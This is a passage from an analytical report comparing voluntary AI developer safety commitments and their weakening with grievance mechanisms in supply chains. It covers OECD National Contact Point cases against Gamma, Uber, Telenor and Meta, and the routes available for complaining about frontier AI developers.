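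A high score does not show that the promise changed anything, either. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the highest scores may reflect what companies were doing anyway. The White House did not set up a system to monitor progress, so nobody recorded what each company did before it signed.

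### The Seoul and Hiroshima commitments

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI developers promised to write safety frameworks for severe risks. This promise was more specific, and outsiders can at least check whether a framework exists. By June 2026, five of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute rated had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral had not.

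The G7's code of conduct, which came out of the Hiroshima Process talks, has 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management, data protection and transparency. Developers can report on how they follow it through a voluntary framework, which is an improvement on the White House commitments, which had no such system. The Future of Life Institute describes the OECD's summary of the reports, published in September 2025, as one of the first comparative views of how developers manage risk. But developers write the reports themselves, so a report can show that a company says it tests its models without showing how well it tests them or what it does when a model fails.

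### The promises that developers weakened

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts on AI and its governance to grade the nine developers from A to F. The experts used public evidence and survey answers from five of the developers. No developer got an overall grade above C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index adds something that the White House study could not show, because it also records changes to the promises themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from pledges to pause on their own as danger approached:

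- Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.
- OpenAI left itself room to adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also weakened its pause commitments.

One expert thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Anthropic's framework still received the best grade of the nine, a B-, for its detailed definitions, thresholds and plans for outside review. A framework can therefore be more thorough than other companies' frameworks while committing its own company to less than before.

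Several frameworks were also weak on who makes safety decisions. OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisory group, and the experts could not tell who had authority over safety decisions at Google DeepMind. Few of the frameworks used numerical thresholds, so outsiders would struggle to tell when a developer had crossed a threshold.

The index also has limits. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or easily distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A developer may therefore lose marks for disagreeing with that call, even if it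 shares information openly. The evidence about the weakened pledges is stronger than the grades, because anyone can compare two published versions of a framework.

### Do AI promises fail for the same reasons?

The percentages from the two records are not directly comparable because the OECD counted how many companies reported each practice, while Wang and colleagues measured how many of its promises each company could show it had kept. But the patterns are similar. Companies do well on promises that cost little or help them sell, and badly on those that are expensive or hard for outsiders to see. For example, every company that signed the White House commitments reported what its models could do, which customers want to know.

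Vague wording contributes to both failures. A company can claim to respect freedom of association, or to "empower" its safety team, without anyone agreeing on what that requires. Both kinds of promise also fail to give an outsider the right to inspect the company and require changes, a right the Accord's engineers had in Bangladesh.

AI developers have less excuse for ignorance than clothing companies, which may not know who makes their cloth. According to the OECD, nearly 70 per cent of a sample of about 450 large companies audited at least some of their direct suppliers, but only about 30 per cent audited any of those suppliers' own suppliers. A developer that promises to test its own model or protect its own weights does not have this problem, because it controls both. It faces a similar difficulty only with promises about what its customers do.

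Clothing brands compete on price, so a brand that pays for safer factories may lose business to one that doesn't. Even so, a brand that had signed the Accord could not stop supporting repairs just because a competitor had refused to sign. Some AI developers, by contrast, have written exceptions into their safety frameworks that let them relax their commitments if competitors don't make similar ones.

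### The case for changing a safety framework

Developers have a reasonable case for revising their frameworks as they learn more. A test designed for an older model may miss a newer one's most dangerous abilities, or force the company to spend money on a danger that turned out to be minor. The OECD recommends policies flexible enough to allow for future developments and describes due diligence as a standard of improvement rather than perfection.

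The argument about rivals has some force. If one careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the most capable models may soon belong to companies that take fewer precautions. The careful developer would then lose money and influence without making anyone safer. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that these proposals depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. The proposals do not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

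If every developer may relax its precautions because a rival has done so, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Each developer also judges for itself whether its rivals have relaxed theirs, and has a strong commercial reason to conclude that they have. The OECD's advice to stop when significant harm is imminent contains no exception for what competitors do.

New knowledge and competition therefore justify different changes. If a developer learns that a test is useless, it can publish the evidence and replace the test with a better one. The Accord's inspectors likewise added boilers to their inspections without relaxing the rules on fire exits. A rival's conduct is not evidence of whether a model is safe. It may be a reason to seek a joint agreement, and the OECD says that responsible business initiatives between competitors usually don't break competition law. But a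 developer that lowers its own precautions because of a rival exposes people to more risk without giving them a say in the decision.

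## Which design features go with remedy?

Complainants do best when the company they accuse would lose something valuable by refusing to cooperate. In three clothing schemes where factories depended on the brands' orders, workers gained something in 41 to 58 per cent of the complaints the schemes decided. In three schemes for palm oil, timber and sugar, where the accused company was a member and could leave, researchers found one possible remedy in 48 complaints. The evidence is weaker for other features, such as independence, deadlines and published findings.

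### Six schemes compared

These figures come from Harrison and Wielga (2023), in *Grievance Mechanisms in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, a study of schemes that companies run with NGOs, unions or other groups. They found 26 such schemes with a complaint procedure, but 20 published nothing about the complaints they received. For the other six, the researchers built a database of human rights complaints and interviewed staff. Two schemes disclosed enough for the researchers to trace the complainants, so they also did 31 interviews about 29 of those cases.

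| Scheme | Who is accused | Complaints | Complainants who gained something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | Members' suppliers | 2,034 | 58% of decided complaints |
| Fair Wear Foundation (clothing) | Members' suppliers | 432 | 56% of decided complaints |
| Fair Labor Association (clothing) | Members' suppliers | 66 | 41% of decided complaints |
| Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil | Members | 39 | One case |
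| Forest Stewardship Council | Members | 8 | None |
| Bonsucro (sugar) | Members | 1 | None |

The percentages exclude complaints that the parties settled and those outside a scheme's remit, which made up more than half of the Accord's. The Fair Labor Association's 41 per cent is 17 cases, about a quarter of all the complaints it received.

Harrison and Wielga attribute the gap mainly to leverage, since a brand can threaten to stop buying from a factory. But nearly all the clothing complaints were about labour, while most of the others were about land. Reinstating a worker usually costs a company much less than giving up part of a plantation, so the gap may partly reflect what complainants asked for. Six schemes are too few to separate the two explanations.

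The palm oil scheme's record also shows that judging mechanisms by their procedures can be misleading. It scored among the best of these schemes on the UN's tests for complaint mechanisms, such as accessibility and transparency, yet it produced one possible remedy in more than ten years.

### What interviews, case files and statistics add

The *Introduction* to *Global Business and Local Struggle* (Connor, Haines and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of ten disputes in India and Indonesia. The workers and communities had used seven mechanisms, including National Contact Points (NCPs), the World Bank Group's CAO and the palm oil scheme. Between 2011 and 2016 the team spoke to 1,100 people and traced the steps that led to each outcome. An earlier report from the project, *Beyond Effectiveness Criteria* (2016), found that none of the ten disputes ended in full remedy, but complainants saw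 some positive result in five.

The team concluded that a mechanism's rules matter, but so does its ability to add to pressure from others, such as a well-organised community, a foreign campaign group or a customer. In a later chapter, *The Promise of Effective NJM Design*, Connor and colleagues argue that research on design often overlooks how unequal the two sides are.

*Understanding the effectiveness of OECD National Contact Points* (Holm 2022) examines what companies promise after talks at an NCP. Alison Holm and Jasper Hotho compiled all 425 complaints filed between 2000 and 2018, picked out the 34 human rights complaints that had produced a commitment, and used 152 documents to classify the promises. Companies promised further dialogue in 21 cases and new policies or practices in 20, but repairs in only five. In one of those five, the Canadian mining company Kinross confirmed that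 it intended to repair homes in Brazil that its explosives had allegedly damaged. Because Holm and Hotho analysed only complaints that led to commitments, their study can't show what distinguished these from complaints that led to none.

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) has gathered opinion and experience on a much larger scale. Its Accountability and Remedy Project covered courts first, then other state bodies in *Improving accountability and access to remedy* (OHCHR 2018), and private mechanisms in 2020. For the last phase, OHCHR used questionnaires and case studies, took part in more than 30 events in 16 countries, and reviewed over 200 reports and submissions. The resulting detailed list of good practices reflects what users and operators think works, but OHCHR did not test whether mechanisms that follow the list compensate more people.

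The largest statistical study, Olsen's *Seeking Justice*, covers over 1,300 allegations against companies in Latin America from 2000 to 2014. It examines why some victims gained access to a court or another mechanism while others did not. According to a review by Vives-Gabriel (2023), Olsen relied mostly on logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome. The strength of the rule of law, the company's profits, whether the company was foreign, and support from local NGOs all made a difference to access. Olsen says she did not examine whether the mechanisms fully remedied the harm to victims who reached them.

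### A cost for refusing to take part

A company that loses nothing by staying away has little reason to negotiate. Besides the clothing schemes, Olsen describes a Peruvian factory that dismissed workers for trying to form a union. Inditex, a retailer that bought from the factory, led talks with labour representatives and other buyers. The factory then reinstated 93 employees and allowed a union.

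A penalty helps complainants only if the company would rather provide a remedy than accept the penalty. It can also fail them by ending the scheme's power over the company. The Forest Stewardship Council expelled the company in all six cases that complainants won, and only one of those companies later reformed and rejoined. In the palm oil scheme, two companies quit after losing, and two others sold the disputed plantation to a non-member. The schemes no longer had a member in breach of their standards, but the complainants still had no remedy. Canada's withdrawal of trade support had a similar weakness, because the mining company it punished hardly needed that support.

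### Power to obtain evidence

An official who can demand a company's documents should reach better-supported decisions. The best evidence is the Yves Rocher case, in which the workers won only on the point they could document.

A complaint about surveillance in Bahrain shows what an office without such power can do. In 2013 campaigners told the British NCP that Bahrain's government had used equipment from the company Gamma to spy on activists. Gamma would not confirm whether Bahrain had its products. Daniel and colleagues report that the NCP found Gamma at fault for not taking steps to deal with such risks, but could not determine what had happened in Bahrain. The finding might improve the company's policies, but an activist seeking compensation would need to know whose software was on her computer.

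Good evidence is not enough, however, as the fishing families at Mundra found when the CAO's critical report brought them no compensation.

### Independence from the company

An independent mechanism can more easily reach unwelcome findings, and complainants notice when independence is missing. Several complainants in Latin America told Harrison and Wielga that corporate interests dominated the Fair Labor Association and limited what it could achieve. One group of workers called its intervention "somewhat timid".

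Even so, the association helped complainants in 17 cases. Bonsucro uses an outside dispute-resolution centre but funds it to decide only three complaints a year. An outside judge with few cases and little power over the company may be fairer than an insider but achieve less. Independence probably matters most for people's willingness to complain and to trust the result. None of the studies isolates its effect on what complainants receive.

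### Support for complainants

Complainants need to gather evidence, translate documents and negotiate with professionals. When Thai and Filipino clothing workers complained about the Swiss company Triumph, the Swiss NCP would neither meet them in their own countries nor pay for travel or translation. Lawyers can make a large difference, as the reported gap between the settlements at Porgera suggests. Olsen's results on local NGOs and the ten disputes in India and Indonesia also suggest that supporting complainants helps.

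But NGOs usually helped with complaints to the palm oil scheme too, and those complaints produced almost nothing. Support can also help people reach an agreement without giving them any means to enforce it. In a complaint about a fish processing plant in Western Sahara owned by the company Sjøvik, the Norwegian NCP paid for a consultant to guide the mediation and reduce the imbalance between the parties. They reached an agreement, but the company appears not to have carried it out fully.

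### Protection from retaliation

A worker who expects to lose her job for complaining will probably stay silent. Partly for this reason, the Accord and the Fair Wear Foundation kept complainants' names out of their public records. They received far more complaints than the other four schemes, but they also advertised much more, by handing out booklets at meetings or posting complaint handlers' phone numbers in factories. We therefore cannot tell how much of the difference was due to confidentiality.

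The counter-example is a complaint about an Indian supplier of the clothing company G-Star. The supplier sued local organisations and then Dutch NGOs for defamation. The lawsuits attracted international attention, and a former Dutch prime minister stepped in to mediate. The parties agreed to set up an ombudsman for labour complaints. The outcome was lucky, and Daniel and colleagues note that similar lawsuits could cripple complainants with less money.

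Protection also limits what researchers can check. The Accord and the Fair Wear Foundation did not release names, so Harrison and Wielga had to accept the two bodies' accounts of who had received what.

### Deadlines

A large company can usually wait longer for a decision than a dismissed worker can. In the Fair Labor Association cases that Harrison and Wielga examined most closely, the remedy consistently left out significant losses, such as the wages workers missed while their case was pending. A deadline should reduce such losses, but none of the studies tests whether it does.

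The Fair Food Program may work quickly more because growers fear losing buyers than because of any timetable, and NCPs routinely miss their deadlines. Slow cases can still succeed, as when ANZ agreed to pay the Cambodian families after six years.

### Published findings

Published findings help mainly when other people use them to press a company. The best example is probably ANZ's payment after the Australian NCP criticised the bank, though the bank may have had other reasons to pay. But of the 250 NCP complaints that Daniel and colleagues examined, only 20 led to a statement by the NCP or the company acknowledging wrongdoing, and in 11 of those 20 nothing else happened.

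### Checks on whether promises were kept

Companies may carry out more of what they promise if they expect somebody to check. Harrison and Wielga's work on the Fair Labor Association shows why checks are necessary. In 25 cases, the association had found a violation and drawn up a plan to correct it. The researchers could ask complainants or other well-informed people about 19 of these cases. In eight of those 19, the complainants had received no remedy. If the researchers had counted every plan as a remedy, the association's success rate would have been about 60 per cent, higher than the other two clothing schemes' figures.

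Even a promise that a company has verifiably kept may not last. In 2013 the factory JoeAnne Dominicana, in the Dominican Republic, dismissed six workers for trying to form a union. It later rehired them, and a labour rights organisation confirmed in 2014 that the factory had carried out most of its plan. Less than a year after the case closed, the union complained again that the factory was trying to drive its members out. Someone who checked only once would have recorded a success, so checks have to continue for as long as the company has a reason to break its promise.

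### How selection can make a mechanism look effective

Suppose that 100 communities each have a dispute with a company. Twenty have strong cases, and companies would settle half of these. The other 80 have weak cases, and companies would settle a tenth of them. A government then opens a complaint office that has no effect on whether companies settle. All the communities with strong cases complain to it, and so do 20 of those with weak ones.

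| | Strong cases | Weak cases | Settlements | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities that complained | 20 | 20 | 12 | 30% |
| Communities that did not | 0 | 60 | 6 | 10% |

The communities that complained did three times as well as those that did not, although the office did nothing for them. If it had rejected the 20 weak complaints, it could have reported a success rate of 50 per cent.

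Selection can also make a useful mechanism look bad. Unions in Turkey and India told Harrison and Wielga that they valued the Fair Labor Association because their countries' courts and labour ministries were not receptive. A mechanism that takes cases others have turned away may have a low success rate and still be the complainants' best chance.

### Secrecy, other pressure and different definitions

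The palm oil scheme may have helped more people than its single recorded remedy suggests. Harrison and Wielga left private settlements out of their analysis because they could not learn the terms. In one such case, the scheme found child labour and improper wage deductions at an Indonesian plantation, then closed the case after the parties settled.

Complaints are also rarely the only pressure on a company. At JoeAnne Dominicana, the labour ministry, a free trade zone council and the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour monitoring group, were all pressing the factory. If the workers' position improved, each could reasonably claim some credit.

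Finally, the studies count different things. Olsen counted access to a mechanism, and Holm counted promises. The choice of measure makes a large difference even within one set of complaints. Of the 250 that Daniel and colleagues studied, 14 per cent had some beneficial result, 1 per cent directly improved conditions for the people harmed, and none led to compensation (the Heineken and ANZ payments came later).

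None of these studies compares complaints that differ only in one design feature. A government could make this comparison fairly cheaply for at least one feature, by offering free legal help to a randomly chosen half of the complainants whose cases its NCP accepts.

### Dialogue or findings?

Holm thinks critics undervalue what talks can achieve besides compensation. In 15 of her 34 cases, the company promised to raise the issue with a government, business partners or others. A finding about the company's own conduct might not have required that. People who favour dialogue also worry that a company will say less to a mediator who may later judge it. Daniel and colleagues want NCPs to investigate and publish a determination whenever mediation fails, and want governments to attach material consequences to a breach.

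The two sides disagree partly about whether the prospect of a finding makes companies more or less willing to settle. Holm's 34 commitments came through 12 NCPs, including the American one, which does not judge companies, and the British one, which does. Companies therefore sometimes make commitments under either approach, but this does not show which approach produces more, because Holm doesn't say how many complaints failed at each office.

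A mechanism can both mediate and make findings. In the Gamma case, the British NCP offered mediation first and made its finding after the talks failed. The CAO's separate tracks help keep what a company says in confidence away from the people who judge the company. This separation is harder for an NCP with one official.

Investigators can also establish the facts before the parties negotiate. At JoeAnne Dominicana, an outside consultant first concluded that the factory had violated the workers' right to organise, and the factory then agreed to a plan under which it rehired them. The Fair Food Program also investigates before it seeks agreement. Investigating first seems better when the parties dispute what happened, since the company can no longer use the talks to deny it. Dialogue alone may be enough when the complaint is about future policy and both sides expect to keep dealing with each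 other. In *Towards More Responsive Redress?*, Connor and colleagues similarly recommend that mechanisms have a range of functions and staff who understand the conflict behind a complaint.

### How strong the evidence is for each feature

The table below rates the evidence that each feature helps people obtain a remedy, including an end to the harm as well as money. "Well supported" means many cases point the same way and show how the feature worked. "Suggestive" means a few cases or an imperfect comparison point that way. "Unknown" means the evidence is missing or too mixed to judge, so the feature may still help. The only well-supported entries are for contracts with workers' organisations, mostly because the Accord's engineers inspected factories, returned to check the repairs and could have a factory barred from supplying the brands.

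| Feature | National Contact Points | Courts and regulators | Company and lender bodies | Multi-stakeholder schemes | Contracts with workers' organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for refusing | Unknown | Suggestive | Unknown | Suggestive | Well supported |
| Power to obtain evidence | Unknown | Suggestive | Unknown | Suggestive | Well supported |
| Independence from the company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Suggestive |
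| Support for complainants | Suggestive | Suggestive | Suggestive | Unknown | Suggestive |
| Protection from retaliation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Suggestive | Suggestive |
| Deadlines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Suggestive |
| Published findings | Suggestive | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Suggestive |
| Checks on promises | Suggestive | Unknown | Unknown | Suggestive | Well supported |

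## How have complaints against technology companies fared?

Technology companies face a growing share of complaints to National Contact Points (NCPs), but the people harmed have gained little from these complaints. According to the OECD, 13 of the 120 new complaints in 2025 concerned the information and communication sector, nearly double its usual share since 2011. The four complaints in the table have led to several critical findings, but there is no public record of a payment to the activists, drivers, phone users or refugees concerned.

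| Company | NCP | Filed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma (surveillance technology) | UK | 2013 | Criticism of its precautions, but no finding on what happened in Bahrain |
| Uber (ride-hailing) | Netherlands | April 2021 | Three adverse findings in May 2025 |
| Telenor (mobile phones) | Norway | July 2021 | Partial agreement in 2022, adverse findings in December 2025 |
| Meta (social media) | Ireland, then the US | December 2021 | Still in progress in November 2025 |

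### Uber and the drivers it blocked

The International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers, a trade union body, complained about Uber's treatment of drivers in countries including India, Nigeria, Costa Rica and the UK. Uber is an American company, but the Dutch NCP took the lead. The OECD explains that drivers in several of these countries have contracts with a Dutch Uber company, and that Uber chose the Netherlands as the place to arbitrate disputes over those contracts.

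Both sides accepted the NCP's offer of help, but mediation never began because they could not agree on its terms of reference. The NCP then examined the complaint itself and found that Uber had fallen short in three areas:

- Pay: Uber had not done enough due diligence on drivers' earnings, and there was a significant risk that they earned less than a living wage.
- Deactivation: when Uber blocked drivers' accounts, it did not meet the Guidelines' requirements on transparency, non-discrimination and complaint procedures. The NCP pointed to the risks of letting algorithms make such decisions and to allegations of racial bias.
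- Consultation: drivers and their representatives had too little say in decisions that affected their rights and working conditions.

A driver loses work as soon as Uber blocks their account, and may not know whether a person or a program made the decision. The NCP could criticise Uber's procedures without determining why any particular driver had lost access. But such a finding does not establish that Uber should restore anyone's account or pay for lost earnings.

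The NCP recommended that Uber work towards a living wage, explain deactivations, give drivers an effective way to challenge them, and talk to drivers' organisations. It promised to review progress after one year, in May 2026, but the OECD's entry on the case includes no result. In *Landmark Statement by the Dutch Government Recommends Uber Address Issues with Wages* (2025), the drivers' alliance IAATW urged the International Labour Conference to draw on the recommendations when writing new standards.

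In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, reversing a lower court, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions. The NCP could criticise Uber without deciding whether drivers were employees, because much of the OECD Guidelines applies to workers whatever their contract. Unlike the NCP, the Dutch data protection authority could impose fines. It fined Uber €10 million for failing to say how long it kept drivers' data and for making it needlessly hard for drivers to see that data, as reported in Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*. Access to their data helps drivers who want to contest a deactivation.

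### How Telenor's customer records reached a military government

Telenor, which is majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. The new military government wanted to intercept calls and messages live and to obtain records of particular customers' past use. Telenor had installed and tested interception equipment under earlier governments' rules, but says it never switched it on. After the coup, it handed over past records every time the military asked. These records can show whom someone called and where the phone was, but not what people said.

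Telenor decided it could not stay in Myanmar. It considered giving back its licence or shutting down the network, then agreed to sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. By November 2021 it was clear that the military would probably approve the sale only if a local partner took a majority stake. The eventual partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, had close ties to the military. The sale closed in March 2022 and included the customer records and the interception equipment.

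Telenor says it could not delete the records first. Its data centre was in an area under martial law, and it believed that employees who deleted data could face execution.

The NCP had known about the danger since July 2021, when SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, filed its complaint on behalf of 474 Myanmar civil society groups, which stayed anonymous for their safety. The NCP accepted the complaint within two months. In December the groups asked whether Telenor would hold back user data while the case was open, and the NCP left the question to the mediators. But Telenor had asked to postpone mediation, citing the safety of its staff, and the talks only started in June 2022, nearly three months after the records were transferred. A court might have considered an injunction, but the NCP could only stress to Telenor that the matter was urgent.

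### What the two sides agreed, and where they fell out

Mediation between Telenor and the complainants produced a partial agreement in July 2022. Both sides acknowledged that every way for Telenor to leave Myanmar had carried severe risks for customers and staff. Telenor promised to pay for an independent study of how the military could use people's digital traces against them. The two sides would then explore a "digital security relief mechanism", some kind of fund for people at risk.

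Telenor and the complainants also disagreed about how former employees should report threats. Telenor invited them to use its internal audit hotline, but they feared that an auditor who worked for Telenor could not protect their identities. Telenor offered pseudonyms, encrypted calls and meetings in Thailand. The complainants say they offered anonymous written accounts instead, but Telenor insisted on interviews.

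The talks collapsed over the fund soon after the study arrived in April 2024. The complainants wanted the fund to pay for safer means of communication and emergency grants. They asked Telenor for $10 for each former customer, or $180 million in total, which was more than the company had received for selling the whole business. Telenor replied that the fund should only teach people about digital risks, and that the proposal departed from the agreed process.

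In its *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025), the Norwegian NCP accepted that Telenor's employees had been in serious danger, but held that the company should not have automatically put them ahead of its customers. It also said Telenor should have reassessed the sale when the local partner emerged and written human rights duties into the contract. Telenor had no exit strategy before the coup, and the NCP thought better planning would have given it more options.

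The NCP recommended that Telenor help set up and finance the relief fund, but named no amount. It quoted the Australian NCP's view, from the ANZ case, that a company might meet its responsibilities by handing over revenue it had earned in breach of the Guidelines. It did not ask Telenor to do so. Telenor (2025) disagreed with several of the conclusions, though it said it would keep exploring the fund, according to Eye on ESG, a law firm's blog.

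### What happens when the company keeps the evidence

Telenor withheld its risk assessments of the sale, saying that disclosure could endanger people in Myanmar. The Norwegian NCP could not tell whether this fear was justified. It had also ruled out accepting confidential material that it could not show the complainants. The only full human rights assessment the NCP received after the coup dealt with abandoning the business or letting it become insolvent, and Telenor did neither.

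Gamma went further in the British case described earlier, refusing to confirm whether Bahrain had its products. In both cases the NCP could still criticise the company's precautions. Telenor's reluctance to share information counted against it to some extent, since the Norwegian NCP noted that it had seen no evidence that Telenor had tried to protect customers whose data the military requested.

But neither NCP could connect the company's product to what happened to a particular person. The Norwegian NCP thought Telenor's records could have been "part of a puzzle" that helped the military identify its opponents. Many other companies hold data that could have served the same purpose, and the NCP left open whether Telenor had contributed to harm in any individual case. A victim would have to prove that contribution to win damages, so a company facing such a complaint has a strong incentive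 to withhold its evidence.

Much of the detail came from journalists instead. In August 2025, four years after the complaint, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that Telenor had given the military data on about 1,300 customers. The NCP asked the company for comment, and Telenor did not dispute the numbers.

### The lawsuit against Telenor

In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit, the Justice and Accountability Initiative, sued Telenor in Norway on behalf of these customers. It says that one prominent opponent of the military was executed and another jailed after their data was released. It is claiming about €9,000 for each of at least 1,253 customers, or roughly €11 million in all, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*.

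B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre* (2026) reports that the lawsuit against Telenor is an opt-out action, which includes everyone affected unless they withdraw. This suits a case in which many victims may be in hiding or may not know that the military has their records. It also makes it practical to bring many claims that would be too small or too dangerous to pursue individually.

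The district court allowed the action to proceed in September 2026. Telenor appealed the following month and denies liability, arguing that its employees risked prison, torture or death if they disobeyed (Cedar News' *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* (2026)). Norwegian police are also investigating whether the company aided and abetted crimes against humanity, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026).

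Eye on ESG cites the case as evidence that NCP complaints can set off lawsuits. The order of events only partly supports this. The claimants gave notice of the lawsuit in October 2025, two months before the NCP published its findings but only weeks after NRK's reports. The complaint may have helped in other ways, since SOMO brought it and also supports the lawsuit. But the reports seem to have mattered more, because they indicated whose data Telenor had handed over.

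### Meta and the Rohingya

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook's role in spreading the hate speech behind the violence "significant", and the company admitted it had not done enough to prevent misuse of its platform.

In December 2021, 16 Rohingya complained about Facebook's owner, Meta, to the NCP in Ireland. They asked for about $1 million in education projects in the Cox's Bazar refugee camp. According to OECD Watch, they hoped mediation would bring a more useful remedy than a court could order, and sooner, because the children in the camp could not wait years for a lawsuit.

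In June 2022 the Irish NCP transferred the complaint to its American counterpart, which does not issue determinations. The OECD's *An NGO & a social media company* still listed the case as in progress in November 2025, nearly four years after the refugees complained.

Lawsuits have not brought the Rohingya any money either. Rohingya living in the United States sued Meta in California in the same week as the NCP complaint, arguing that it had designed Facebook in a way that encouraged hateful content. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). The court relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users post. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that the lower court had dismissed the case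 without mentioning that law. Two of the claimants asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed their request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). Lawyers in London also announced a claim in December 2021.

Section 230 does not stop an NCP from examining Meta's conduct, because NCPs apply the OECD Guidelines rather than rules on legal liability. This is an advantage of the procedure, but the refugees can hardly benefit from it while their complaint is with the American NCP.

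The facts about how Myanmar's military used Facebook are much better established now than in 2021. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. The judges examined a network of 43 Facebook pages linked to the military and treated the hate speech campaign as part of the evidence of genocidal intent. They rejected the separate claim that the posts were direct incitement to genocide. The court made no finding about Meta because it can rule only on states, as Solomon (2026) notes in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?*

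Outsiders could count the military's posts because they were public. It is much harder to show how Facebook's algorithms promoted those posts, because Meta holds most of the evidence. Perhaps nobody can determine whether a particular attacker had seen them.

### Would a complaint make an AI developer answer questions?

The OECD groups AI and social media companies in one sector, so its figures do not show whether anyone has filed a complaint against a frontier AI developer. *Advocacy to OECD to slow down AGI developers*, a proposal to the campaign group PauseAI, suggests using the OECD Guidelines to question companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence. Its author calls this a "discovery process" and expects the answers to provide material for lawsuits, press coverage and campaigns. The author worked on an earlier complaint about a BP pipeline and says it helped prompt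 a British government investigation, but concedes that AI may be different.

An NCP can ask a company for documents but can't compel it to hand them over, as a court can through discovery in a lawsuit. Gamma and Telenor both withheld the evidence that mattered most. An AI developer could likewise refuse to release test results or logs, arguing that they would reveal trade secrets or help people misuse its models. The confidentiality rules would also prevent campaigners from publishing most of what the developer did disclose during the proceedings.

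A complaint can still get a company to explain itself in public. The Norwegian NCP sent both sides written questions and published a detailed account of the answers. The account shows, for example, that Telenor never spoke to the local partner that would control its customers' data. A similar account of why a developer released a model, or weakened a promise to pause, would be useful to journalists and regulators even if it contained no secret documents.

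To get such an account, campaigners would need credible information about a specific failing, not just questions. They could then compare that failing with the OECD's guidance on AI. They could also represent many people at once, as SOMO did, which would help where each user had lost too little to complain alone. But individual injuries are hard to trace to a particular model, so the complaint would probably have to be about the developer's precautions. The most likely result would then be a recommendation to change a policy.

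The choice of NCP would matter a great deal. Most leading developers are American, so a case filed in Europe could end up with the American NCP, as the Meta complaint did. The Uber case suggests that if a developer's European subsidiary contracts with the affected users, complainants have a good argument for keeping the case in that subsidiary's country.

The procedure is also far too slow to influence the release of a particular model. The Uber and Telenor cases each took more than four years, while leading developers now release new models every few months. An NCP is therefore unlikely to help campaigners much if they want to slow AI development, and it could not have ordered Telenor to delay a sale. A complaint about a lasting practice, such as how a developer handles warnings of misuse, is more likely to still be relevant when the NCP reaches a conclusion.

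## Where can someone complain about a frontier AI developer today?

Several authorities will accept a complaint about a frontier AI developer, but none is likely to get the complainant any money. In Canada, one person's complaint grew into a three-year investigation that led OpenAI to change how it handles personal data, but no one was paid. In Europe, a 2024 complaint about ChatGPT was still pending after two years and five months. The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain about a chatbot, but only companies that build on a model can complain that its developer broke the rules for models. Some families who sued over teenagers' suicides have settled, but the terms are secret.

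### Data protection complaints in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can complain to a national authority, free of charge, that a company has mishandled their personal data. The authority can order the company to correct the data, delete it or stop using it, and can impose a fine of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. It cannot award damages, so the person has to sue for them. The law applies to AI developers because they train models on text about real people, and the models sometimes generate false statements about those people.

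If a company operates across Europe, the authority in the country of its main European office takes the lead. For OpenAI that has been Ireland's Data Protection Commission since February 2024.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024, alleging that ChatGPT gave out inaccurate personal data and that OpenAI would not let the person concerned see what it held about them. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement, and OpenAI sent the complainant an answer that noyb considered incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone. In January 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed the complaint, the Irish authority passed it to a complaint-handling unit. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the case as pending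 in autumn 2026.

The second complaint concerns a Norwegian user whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and adjust the model so that it stopped producing inaccurate results. noyb (2025) also argued that Norway should not hand the case to Ireland, because OpenAI's Dublin address was "probably just a pro forma office". Ireland took the lead anyway, and the case was still pending 20 months after noyb filed it.

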